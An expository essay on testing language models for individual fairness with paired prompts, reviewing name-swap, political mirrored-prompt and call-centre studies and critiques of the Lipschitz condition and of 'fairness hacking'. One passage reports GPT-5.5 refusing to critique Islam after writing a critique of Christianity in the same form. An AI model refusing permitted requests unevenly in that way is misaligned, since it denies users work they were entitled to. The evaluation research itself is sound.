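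## What paired-prompt tests of language models have found

Researchers have run many paired-prompt tests on language models, but few mention the Lipschitz condition. They usually assume that both prompts deserve equal treatment, which amounts to setting d to 0, or they allow the same small difference for every pair. Unlike Whelan's, none of the tests below uses graded distances. Their results are still useful when the change between prompts doesn't affect the right answer.

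### Names and stated identities

In the largest of these tests, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different stored user names, chosen to suggest a gender and a race. They tested six pre-2025 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. They used GPT-4o as the LLM judge and also to sort the messages into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter. These tasks covered about a third of all prompts.

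The judge rated GPT-4o mini's responses to 100,000 random chats, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in average quality by gender or race. This doesn't rule out better answers for women on some prompts and for men on others.

OpenAI reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some domains with older models. Story writing had the highest rate of any task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest of any model. Style also differed slightly. The judge rated GPT-4o mini's response to a female name as the one in plainer language for 53% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference.

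To check the judge, the researchers asked crowd workers to look for the same stereotypes in a sample of response pairs:

| Names compared | Correlation between judge and people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but the table makes that finding hard to trust, especially for Hispanic names.

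Setting the distance between names to 0 is reasonable for nearly every request, but a name is a small part of what distinguishes real users. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of conversations at the time. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't capture differences in how people write or what they ask about.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* describes a smaller test in which users stated their identity directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered 30 requests for career advice, each with an introduction such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The eight identities combined age, gender and whether the user was born in the US. Neither model refused any request, so the response distance for refusal was 0.

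The differences were in tone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but all the published averages are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that they are counts per response. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 responses to younger US-born men and 12 in 30 responses to older US-born women, a difference of one word in every three responses.

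Even this small difference may be chance. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, or 224 comparisons, and didn't correct for the number of tests. If identity had no effect, about 11 would still look significant at the usual 5% level. The paper publishes eight comparisons, chosen for their large effects, and three have p-values below 0.05. The researchers call the findings exploratory, which seems right. Each model answered each prompt only once, so there was no same-prompt baseline either.

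It isn't obvious that d should be 0 for these users. Someone early in a career may need to be more careful about taking over a project than a senior colleague, so slightly more cautious advice could be better.

### How a small average can hide a large gap

The stereotype rate in the OpenAI study is a signed average. For a prompt x, the score is

h(x) = P(the two responses fit a harmful stereotype) − P(they fit the reverse of it),

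where one response is to a name from group A and the other to a name from group B. The overall score, H, is the average of h(x) over all prompts. As explained earlier, the subtraction makes chance differences cancel, and for the "ece" prompt it gives a score of 0.43.

Averaging over prompts can make such a gap almost disappear. If one prompt in 430 scored 0.43 and all the others scored 0, H would be 0.1%, about the level OpenAI reported. H would also be 0.1% if every prompt scored 0.001, so the published average can't show which pattern occurred. In a million prompts, the first pattern would include more than 2,300 severe violations, while the second would include none that a user could notice.

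Gaps in opposite directions also cancel when averaged. Scores of 0.43 on one prompt and −0.43 on another average to 0, though the model treats users unequally on both. The researchers rarely saw negative scores, so this probably mattered less.

A gap can also disappear within a single prompt, because each response uses a random name from the group's list. Suppose the "ece" prompt produced education projects 30% of the time for every male name, 10% of the time for half of the female names, and 50% of the time for the other half. Both groups would average 30%, so h(x) would be 0, yet two female names could have a response distance of 0.40. In this respect, the score is closer to a measure of group fairness than of individual fairness.

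A Lipschitz score would keep the unsigned distance for each prompt and pair of names, and report the violation rate or the largest excess alongside the average. This would take many responses per prompt, which is impractical for a million prompts. A tester could use the signed score to find the worst few hundred prompts and then compute the Lipschitz score for those.

### Pairs that differ by more than they should

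Swapping a stored name leaves the request itself unchanged. When researchers rewrite the request, they can easily change what a good answer would be.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, presents a tool called CAFFE that treats unequal responses as a software defect, or "fairness bug". GPT-4o mini wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each combination of a stereotype, from 1,508 in an existing dataset, and a type of request, such as a question or a recommendation. One prompt in each pair is about a disadvantaged group and the other is about an advantaged group. CAFFE reports a bug if the similarity between the two responses is below a threshold, which was 0.9 in the main tests. In the Lipschitz condition, D is therefore 1 minus the similarity, and d is 0.1 for every pair.

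On a sample of 10,858 pairs, GPT-4o mini failed 75%, Mistral 7B failed 89% and Llama 2 7B failed 93%. All three models are now old. The researchers got these figures by comparing responses with latent semantic analysis, which infers the similarity of texts from the words that tend to occur together. When they instead used embeddings from BERT, an early language model, GPT-4o mini failed about 6% at most, and the other two failed under 10%.

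The researchers preferred latent semantic analysis because it found the most bugs, but by that standard a measure that failed every pair would be the best. They argue similarly when comparing CAFFE with an earlier tool, METAL. In a toxicity detection task, Llama 2 failed about 32% of METAL's tests and 94% of CAFFE's. The researchers present the higher rate as better detection, but it could equally mean more false alarms. Deciding between a failure rate of 75% and one of 6% requires people to judge which responses are actually unfair, and the paper doesn't compare its results with such judgments.

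It also has no same-prompt baseline. In the final experiment, each model answered each prompt only once. GPT-4o mini's answers to paired questions had an average similarity of 0.80, but two answers to the same question might have been no more similar.

The choice of d is just as doubtful. In one example pair, the first prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second asks the same about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss prejudice that straight men don't face, so a distance of 0.1 between the prompts is too small. The researchers accept that some differences in meaning are appropriate and leave the final verdict to a human tester.

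Zhong and colleagues tried to change only a question's style, using Llama 2 13B to imitate Black and White men and women. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, used a person's census details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right 75% of the time when the question was in the Black male style, 70% for each White style and 60% for the Black female style.

Their main measure comes close to the D in the Lipschitz condition. For a task t and two groups g and g′, it is

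D(P(Ŷ | t, g), P(Ŷ | t, g′)),

the distance between the distributions of the model's answers Ŷ to the two groups' prompts. Total variation is one of the distances they suggest, though for the income task they used a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. The largest value was 0.16. It fell to about 0.09 when they took the majority answer over several wordings. As in the earlier example with two wordings, averaging over each group's wordings can hide differences between them.

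Their second measure, subgroup sensitivity, describes how much responses to the same prompt vary, so it would work better as a baseline than as a measure of sensitivity. They define it as the conditional entropy H(Ŷ | X, t, g), which is how unpredictable the answer remains once the exact wording X is known. A model that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another would have a sensitivity of 0, although its answer depends entirely on the wording.

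The most serious problem is in the rewritten prompts. In one published example, the White male version included the details of a 52-year-old self-employed manager. The Black female version, as printed, began "Hey girl", spelled education as "edumacation", left out all the facts about the man and ended with Llama's apology for being unable to fulfil the request. OpenThinker answered the first correctly and the second wrongly. Without those facts, the two prompts are far from distance 0, yet the paper attributes the wrong answer to sensitivity to style on the grounds that the facts were identical. The second prompt is also a caricature, so it is poor evidence about how chatbots respond to real Black women.

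### Flipped decisions and chance

Companies have begun to use language models to assess call-centre staff. The model reads the transcript of a call and answers questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The scores can affect pay and promotion. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details they considered irrelevant, such as the agent's name or past scores, and measured how often the yes-or-no decision changed. This flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

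Two of the models had almost the same flip rate but very different same-prompt baselines:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate after a change | 10.57% | 10.88% |
| Flip rate with no change | 0% | 9% |
| Difference | 10.57 points | 1.88 points |

The first model always gave the same decision when the transcript was unchanged, so the edits account for all of its flips. The second model often changed its decision even on an identical transcript, so most of its flips would probably have happened without the edits.

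It is possible to say more precisely what the difference measures. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p for one version of a transcript and q for the other. The total variation distance D is |p − q|. If the tester collects one answer to each version, the chance that they disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The chance that two answers to the same version disagree is 2p(1 − p) for the first version and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two baselines gives

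p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)² = D².

The flip rate minus the baseline is therefore the average squared response distance, if the baseline covers both versions. For the first model, p and q are always 0 or 1, so D is 1 for 10.57% of pairs and 0 for the rest. With d = 0, the pairs where D is 1 violate the Lipschitz condition by the largest possible amount.

For the second model, the average of D² is 0.0188. D could be 1 for 1.88% of pairs and 0 for the others, or about 0.14 for every pair. The mean distance could therefore be anywhere from 0.019 to 0.14, a range that includes values above the first model's mean of 0.106. The flip rates show that severe violations are much more common with the first model, but a tester would have to collect many decisions on each version to find out which model has the larger mean excess.

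A baseline of 0% doesn't prove that the first model is biased against any group, because the model might change its decision after any small edit, even one that swaps one man's name for another's. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political questionnaires, warns that removing randomness from a model's output can hide variation and make the results more sensitive to the prompt's wording. A better control for changing Michael to Priya would be changing Michael to another common male name from the same background.

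Across all 18 models, the baseline flip rate averaged 3.80%. Changing only names that suggest ethnicity raised the average to 6.02%, a fairly small effect beyond chance, and adding cues such as a few words of Spanish raised it to 9.71%. Information about past performance had a larger effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. Instructions to be fair helped only modestly.

Some of the changes probably deserve a distance above 0. Claude 4 Sonnet checked that each edited transcript kept its meaning, but the right score could still have changed. In one test, the researchers replaced "I see" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". Asked whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, a human assessor might reasonably answer "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Setting the distance to 0 for every difference in manner is a judgment about what makes a good call.

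### Mirrored political prompts

Political tests use mirrored pairs of prompts that deliberately differ in political viewpoint. One prompt might ask for the case for Democratic healthcare policies and the other for the case for Republican ones. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each pair of responses was even-handed, meaning that both were helpful, with similar depth and similarly strong evidence.

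Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. If we treat each score as the share of pairs that passed, subtracting it from 100% gives the share that violated Dwork's condition, with the distance d between prompts set to 0 and some slack allowed for differences between responses. We don't know how much slack, because that depends on what the judge considered similar. Anthropic points out that nearly every pair would fail under a strict enough rule, such as one requiring "although" in the same place in both responses.

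The differences among the top four models are too small to matter, as Anthropic says. When people graded pairs in a similar exercise, they agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The models also ran under different conditions, so s in the notation used earlier was not the same for every model. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

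Anthropic also reported refusal rates, which ranged from nearly 0% for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. These rates alone can't show political bias, because a model could refuse both sides equally often. A Lipschitz score would require the difference between the refusal rates for the two prompts in each pair.

The choice of judge model affected some results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the scores they gave differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

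Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own test found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's earlier models. This is consistent with the lower score Anthropic gave GPT-5, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still score below its competitors.

Newer models did much worse on a stricter test from the Center for AI Safety. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, paired topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each one. GPT-5.5, as judge, compared the two responses using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and unequal scepticism. This produced a score for sentiment consistency. The judge also rated how helpful each response was. Some of the results were:

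| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The percentages from the two tests aren't comparable because the tests use different response distances. The first mainly measures whether both sides got a proper answer, while the second measures small differences in framing. The results therefore don't show that Gemini became far less fair between versions 2.5 and 3.1.

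The second score is useful because a model can easily score well on sentiment consistency by hedging every political answer, which treats both sides alike but helps neither. The earlier chatbot satisfies the Lipschitz condition in a similar way, by refusing everything. But the name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, because only the sentiment score compares the two sides. The judge rates the helpfulness of each response separately and the researchers average the ratings, so a model that helps one side fully and the other not at all could score the same as a model that half-helps both.

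Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to do better on both. For the prompts about framing, they multiplied a reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a useless answer received no reward however balanced it was. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. This suggests that the low scores of larger models are not an unavoidable result of being helpful, at least as this judge measures it.

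### Whether mirrored prompts are at distance zero

Two prompts that ask for opposite arguments can't be at distance 0 if the scored feature is the argument itself. Paired-prompt tests can therefore require only that the responses match in certain features, such as whether the chatbot complies and how much effort it makes.

This is convincing for compliance, because a chatbot that will write a persuasive essay for one mainstream party should write one for the other. It is also fairly convincing for depth and tone.

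If two mirrored prompts ask which research supports each side of a dispute, and one side has ten good studies while the other has two, honest answers should differ in strength. The value of d for strength of evidence should therefore be well above 0. A chatbot could raise its even-handedness score by making the evidence look equal, but this would mislead both users. Anthropic wants Claude to be both even-handed and accurate, and these aims conflict on such a topic unless the judge allows for the state of the evidence.

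Pairs of people or institutions raise a similar difficulty. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, and criticised particular laws and movements instead. The refusal is hard to defend, because the two requests had the same form. Differences in the content of the critiques are harder to judge, because the religions have different histories. Differences between responses about Obama and Reagan are also harder to judge, because the two did different things in office.

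Phan and colleagues argue that each rhetorical choice may be defensible by itself and that bias becomes visible only in aggregate. That is a good reason to record which side each difference favours. If the topics are fairly chosen, legitimate differences should favour the left about as often as the right and roughly cancel, leaving any consistent lean. Their sentiment score measures how much the two responses diverge but not in which direction, so legitimate differences always lower it. Cancellation was a weakness of the signed score for names because every difference there counted as a violation, but it would be an advantage here because some differences are justified.

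*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses pairs for which a distance of 0 is easier to defend. It gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, so the same law should lead to the same analysis. It also scored control pairs to measure how much the analyses differ for other reasons. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between main and control scores, although their control scores were similar to those of other models. These gaps are better evidence of bias than raw differences would be.

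Even these pairs may not be at distance 0 if the model has information about the countries. Much of the Qwen models' gap came from pairs in which they rejected the scenario's premise for only one country, which happened in 22.3% of pairs for one model and 14.2% for the other. Rejecting a premise can be correct, for example when a scenario describes an invasion that never took place. But no other model tested did this for only one country in more than 2.8% of pairs, so the facts can't have required most of the Qwen models' rejections.

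*Polistemics* (2026) removed this knowledge by giving models evidence about political parties and replacing the parties' real names with labels such as "Party A". If a model treats two parties differently under their real names but not under the labels, the names are responsible. If the difference remains under the labels, it probably comes from the evidence. A tester can also pair two prompts that present the same evidence, one with the real name and one with the label. There is a clear reason to set d = 0 for this pair, because the user asks what the evidence supports and the evidence is identical.

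## What a good or bad score would show about fairness

Someone who reads that a chatbot almost never violates the Lipschitz condition will probably conclude that it is fair. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The score is accurate for the requests that people really send.
2. The similarity metric d reflects which differences should matter.
3. Treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness.

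Careful sampling can support the first premise, at least for a stated type of request. The other two are harder to defend.

### Equal but bad treatment

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives two counterexamples to the third premise. In "Universal Rejection", a system advises a college to turn down every applicant. In "High Risk", a tool that predicts reoffending satisfies the condition, and its designers then raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so the tool still satisfies the condition.

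A chatbot that refuses every request is like Universal Rejection. A chatbot that takes two points off every résumé's score is like High Risk, which is harder to spot because the responses still vary. Räz (2023) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that reversing every decision also preserves the condition. Suppose a benefits chatbot tells every eligible claimant that they don't qualify and every ineligible claimant that they do. The response distance for each pair is the same as for a chatbot that is always right, so any score calculated from D and d would be the same for both chatbots.

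*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) holds that fairness is always comparative. On that view, these cases would probably be wrong but not unfair. A university that rejects someone who later graduates with distinction elsewhere may have made a mistake, but the applicant has a stronger complaint if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

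This is largely a disagreement about the word "unfair", but lowering every score equally can also affect groups unequally. Suppose a recruiter interviews everyone who scores at least 6, and the chatbot starts scoring every résumé one point lower. If 40% of one group's applicants had scored between 6 and 7, and 10% of another's, the share of applicants who lose an interview is four times as large in the first group. Räz describes a similar case and notes that the unequal effect depends on the threshold staying the same.

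Dwork and colleagues pair the condition with a loss function, which rules out rejecting every applicant ("Universal Rejection") if the college benefits from admitting good students. But the organisation, the trusted owner of the data, or both define the loss, and the people affected have no say. A company that pays for every word its chatbot writes might minimise its loss by giving everyone short, unhelpful answers.

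A tester therefore needs to report quality from the user's side, such as the share of responses that name the right benefit. A refusal of a legitimate request should count as a failure. The figures should come from the same responses as the fairness score, and the tester should give them for each group as well as overall. Suppose d is 0 between two dialects:

| Chatbot | Excess between dialects | Correct, first dialect | Correct, second dialect |
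|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Advises everyone badly | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Advises well but slightly unevenly | 0.03 | 93% | 90% |

The third chatbot has the worst fairness score, but speakers of both dialects would be much better off using it. Reporting answer quality also shows who is worse off, which Ben-David and colleagues think any meaningful notion of individual fairness should identify. It can also reveal when a chatbot has poor difference awareness, meaning that it treats people alike when they need different answers.

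### The moral judgements inside the metric

The second premise, that the metric d is right, depends on a moral judgement that the condition can't supply. Fleisher compares two universities that use software trained on their past admissions decisions. At one, the software learns to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because racism there holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they tend to have less access to test preparation, and its software learns to admit more of them. For each university, someone could construct a metric under which the software satisfies the condition. A good score therefore shows only that a system conforms to the judgements built into its metric.

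Fleisher sees promise in the reply that the metric is still a useful way to combine those judgements. For example, once people agree that dialect is irrelevant to a benefits claim, a tester can search thousands of responses for cases where dialect made a difference. The condition then helps testers apply a view of fairness that people have to define separately.

A further objection is that no metric exists for some tasks. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still can't choose between her and Bridget, although it prefers Claire with the higher score to Claire with the lower one. Fleisher infers that Bridget is at a distance of about 0 from both versions of Claire, while the two versions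 are further apart than that, which breaks the triangle inequality.

The weak step is inferring a distance of 0 from being undecided about who is better. A metric measures how different two people are, not which is better. It could put Bridget at 0.3 from both versions of Claire, and the two versions at 0.05 from each other, without violating the rules for a metric. But the committee could then give Bridget and Claire quite different chances, even if fairness requires equal ones. This matters for a chatbot that ranks applicants, but much less for one that answers factual questions.

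### The Earthmover theorem

Even with the right metric and no violations, two groups can get very different results, as in the earlier example of a group with mostly poor credit. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if D is total variation, then for any outcome and any two groups S and T,

|average probability in S − average probability in T| ≤ d<sub>EM</sub>(S, T),

where d<sub>EM</sub> is the Earthmover distance between the groups.

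The limit follows from matching every member of S with a member of T, or with shares of several members. The condition allows the probabilities for two matched people to differ by at most the distance between them, so the gap between the groups' average probabilities can't exceed the average distance between matched people. This holds for every matching, and the smallest average distance any matching can give is the Earthmover distance.

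Suppose users send two kinds of request, at distance 0.5 from each other. One group sends the first kind 80% of the time, and the other group sends it 20% of the time. To turn one mix into the other, 60% of the requests have to move a distance of 0.5, so the Earthmover distance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A chatbot reaches this limit if it answers the first kind fully with probability 0.9 and the second kind with probability 0.4:

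- first group: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- second group: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

The response distance between the two kinds is 0.5, exactly what d allows. The chatbot has no violations and no excess, yet one group gets full answers 80% of the time and the other only 50%. (With d = 0.5 under the log-ratio distance, the largest possible gap would be about 0.15.)

Suppose the same benefits question is written in standard English and in a dialect. A crude text metric might put the two versions at distance 0.5. A chatbot that often misunderstands the dialect could then get a perfect score even though dialect speakers get far fewer full answers. The right distance for this pair is 0, which permits no gap in how often the two versions get full answers.

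If the two kinds of prompt differ in substance, the gap between their responses may be legitimate. One group might mostly ask when an office opens, while the other asks how to appeal against a decision, which is harder to answer fully. But the distance between the prompts also lets a hostile company treat one group worse without violating the condition. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who replaces a reasonable but less generous loan offer with a message meant to drive customers away, knowing that most of one group will see it.

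A regulator could also demand equal results for the two groups, but Dwork and colleagues find that when the groups are very different, adding this parity requirement to the full condition leaves only trivial solutions, such as treating everyone identically. They suggest relaxing the condition between the groups or adjusting the metric to bring the groups closer together. In the example with two kinds of request, reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0.1 would limit the gap to 0.06.

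The theorem also implies that if the measured gap were 0.4, with enough data to rule out chance, at least one pair of requests would violate the condition, even if the tester had never compared those two.

### Räz on manipulating a system that passes

Räz shows that a system that satisfies the condition can become worse for one group and still satisfy it. Suppose half the job applicants in one group score 0.6 and half score 0.2, while everyone in another group scores 0.4. Both groups average 0.4. The employer then lowers every 0.6 to 0.4. No two applicants' scores are further apart than before, so the condition still holds, but the first group's average has fallen to 0.3.

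The employer could also "fold" part of the scale, which reverses the order of the scores within it. Applicants who scored 0.5 and 0.6 might then score 0.5 and 0.4. Their scores are as far apart as before, but the better applicant now has the lower one.

Räz thinks that changes that bring scores closer together without reordering them could arise without anyone intending them, for example when a company sorts people into equal-sized risk bands. A chatbot developer might do something similar by shortening all long medical answers, which would mainly affect whichever group had been getting them.

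One could reply that the method works only when the groups' scores are distributed differently, and that the Earthmover theorem limits the gap it can open. If d equals the original differences in score, the Earthmover distance between these two groups is 0.2, so no such change could open a gap larger than 0.2. Comparing the groups' averages would also reveal the change, which is why Räz recommends combining individual and group measures.

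Räz also argues that every possible system satisfies the condition if the input data distinguish every person and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1. A chatbot with memory nearly meets the first requirement, because hardly any two users have the same history.

Defenders can reply that the purpose of "fairness through awareness" is to make people choose a metric openly, and that a regulator would reject a metric that excused everything. Räz accepts that openness has value but asks why it requires a metric. For chatbots, one answer is that a metric lets a tester check each response against a limit set in advance. A rule that preserves the order of applicants could do this for rankings, but most chatbot answers have no order to preserve.

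### Eva and base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues for keeping the idea behind the condition but applying it to groups. A base rate is the share of a group that has the trait a system is trying to predict. Base rate tracking requires that

difference in average predictions = difference in base rates.

Half of this requirement, that the left side must not exceed the right, has the same form as the Lipschitz condition. It compares groups instead of individuals, with the difference in average predictions in place of D and the difference in base rates in place of d. For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another qualify for a benefit. If a chatbot gives them average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of qualifying, its predictions differ by 0.4, twice the 0.2 allowed by the difference in base rates.

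Eva prefers the group version because individuals have no base rates, so the individual version needs someone to supply a similarity metric. If a second algorithm supplies it, we need to know whether that algorithm is fair, and applying the Lipschitz condition to it would require another metric. Several equally accurate models may also imply very different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them. Letting users choose doesn't solve this, because someone who is optimistic about race relations might pick a metric that can't detect racial bias.

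Eva raises a serious problem for a complete metric, but a much smaller one for a test of chosen pairs, because a tester often doesn't need an algorithm to supply the metric. For benefits claims, the law can settle many of the distances, and a tester who changes only a name can defend a distance of zero (d = 0) without predicting anything.

Base rate tracking can also miss unfairness within a group. If a chatbot swaps its predictions for a qualified and an unqualified member, the group's average doesn't change. Eva concedes that the Lipschitz condition could detect this, given a suitable metric, but argues that other group measures, such as error rates, would catch realistic cases. Those measures work for benefits claims, where someone can check who really qualified, but not for requests such as writing a short story, where there is no trait to predict and therefore no base rate.

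*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* argues that the two approaches aren't fundamentally in conflict, and Fleisher thinks using them together should be standard practice. On that view, a good individual fairness score is evidence of fairness, but a large, unexplained gap between groups can outweigh it.

### From a bad score to unfairness

The opposite inference, from a bad score to unfairness, also needs three premises:

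1. The measured difference is real, not chance.
2. The metric d isn't too small.
3. Treating similar people differently is unfair to one of them.

Repeated responses and a same-prompt baseline can show that a model's answers to two similar prompts differ by more than chance. The difference is plausibly unfair when it leaves someone worse off, and Fleisher accepts that clear violations of the Lipschitz condition are evidence of unfairness. Ben-David and colleagues add that individual unfairness should always be provable from a small set of cases. Two cases are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition, so a user could complain by showing that someone in the same position got a better answer.

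The second premise fails most often, because a metric that is too strict makes good answers count as violations. Dwork and colleagues prove that satisfying the condition can make some loss unavoidable. In their setting, we can think of each prompt as having its own ideal response. Giving prompt x the response meant for prompt y incurs a loss of d(x, y), which is small when the prompts are similar. They consider the log-ratio distance and the metric's doubling dimension, which is the smallest k for which 2<sup>k</sup> balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the space. When k is high, a prompt can have a huge number of neighbours that are far from one another.

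They construct spaces, with a doubling dimension of at most a constant times k, in which every mapping that satisfies the condition has an average loss of at least k/100. The proof works by contradiction. With k = 10, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some prompt x has about a million neighbours within distance 10 that are more than 5 apart from one another.
2. If the average loss were below 0.1, at least a tenth of these neighbours, or about 105,000, would get a response very close to their ideal at least half the time.
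3. By the condition, x must get each of those responses with a probability of at least 0.5 × e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.000023.
4. The responses are all different, so these probabilities add up to about 2.4. That is impossible, because they can't exceed 1.

Prompts may be in a similar position under a crude text metric. Changing a word or two in a question produces a vast number of close neighbours, many of which need different answers. This suggests that a useful assistant would have to violate the condition under such a metric, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because real prompts may not form one of the high-dimensional spaces it applies to. Many prompts can also share one good answer, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. The result doesn't carry over to total variation, under which the condition allows any difference between responses to prompts at distance 1 or more. The guaranteed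 loss is also tiny, since two random points in the space are typically about 140k apart.

For a particular pair of prompts, a simpler argument does prove the point. Suppose no answer is right for both prompts, and the chatbot answers them correctly with probabilities p and q. The total variation distance is then at least p + q − 1, so the condition requires

p + q ≤ 1 + d.

In the earlier example, the instructions to give and to withhold a study drug had an embedding distance of 0.04. A system that satisfied the condition could follow them correctly at most 52% of the time on average. Any reliable assistant must therefore violate the condition under this metric, so a bad score may be a sign of competence.

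*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes a relaxed condition that has to hold only near each input. That wouldn't help here, because the problem arises with the closest prompts, which the relaxed condition still covers. A bad score is much better evidence of unfairness when people can check the reason for the distance between two prompts, as when two claimants differ only in name.

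### Metrics chosen to flatter a model

A developer with a bad score could try to fix the chatbot, or could look for a metric that makes it look fair. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare the second response to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In one form they describe, a company adds attributes to the test or removes them, for example by leaving out dialect. In the other, it tries many fairness metrics and reports only the one that makes its system look fair.

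No single metric suits every use of a chatbot, as Anthis and colleagues argue, so developers will have many to choose from. Five scored features, four embedding models and three scales for d already give 60 possible scores. If each had an independent 5% chance of making a bad model look fair, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95%. Real scores would be correlated, which lowers that figure, but the developer could also keep adding options.

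Meding and Hagendorff discuss two safeguards used against p-hacking, which are registering a test with a neutral party before running it and publishing the results whatever they are. They consider safeguards against searching through metrics to be at a very early stage. They also discuss the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This correction can help a developer who wants to find no difference. With 20 features, each one needs a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%, so adding irrelevant features makes a real difference easier to miss. Reporting confidence intervals for every feature is safer, because a wide interval shows that the test could have missed a large gap.

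A model can also be trained to improve its score. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* tests a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs during training. On a set of indoor photographs, it cut the mean excess to 0.006, compared with 0.214 for the best competing method, at about the same accuracy. The tasks were labelling objects and estimating depth and the angles of surfaces, so the improvement did not make anyone's treatment fairer. The paper recommends publishing the source of the tolerance, how the auditor sampled pairs, and the accuracy of the same version of the model. These details would help outsiders see what a score measures.

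Disclosure still leaves the developer in charge of the metric. Dwork and colleagues have a separate data owner do even the classification. For a chatbot, an outside auditor could play a similar role by setting the metric and the test pairs before seeing any results. Many of the pairs should have d = 0, because rescaling the metric can't make unequal responses to them acceptable. The auditor can also try the whole evaluation on chatbots with known faults, such as one that refuses everyone and one that gives worse answers in a particular dialect. The first should fail on quality and the second on fairness. If either chatbot passes the test it should fail, the auditor should correct the evaluation before using it on the developer's chatbot.
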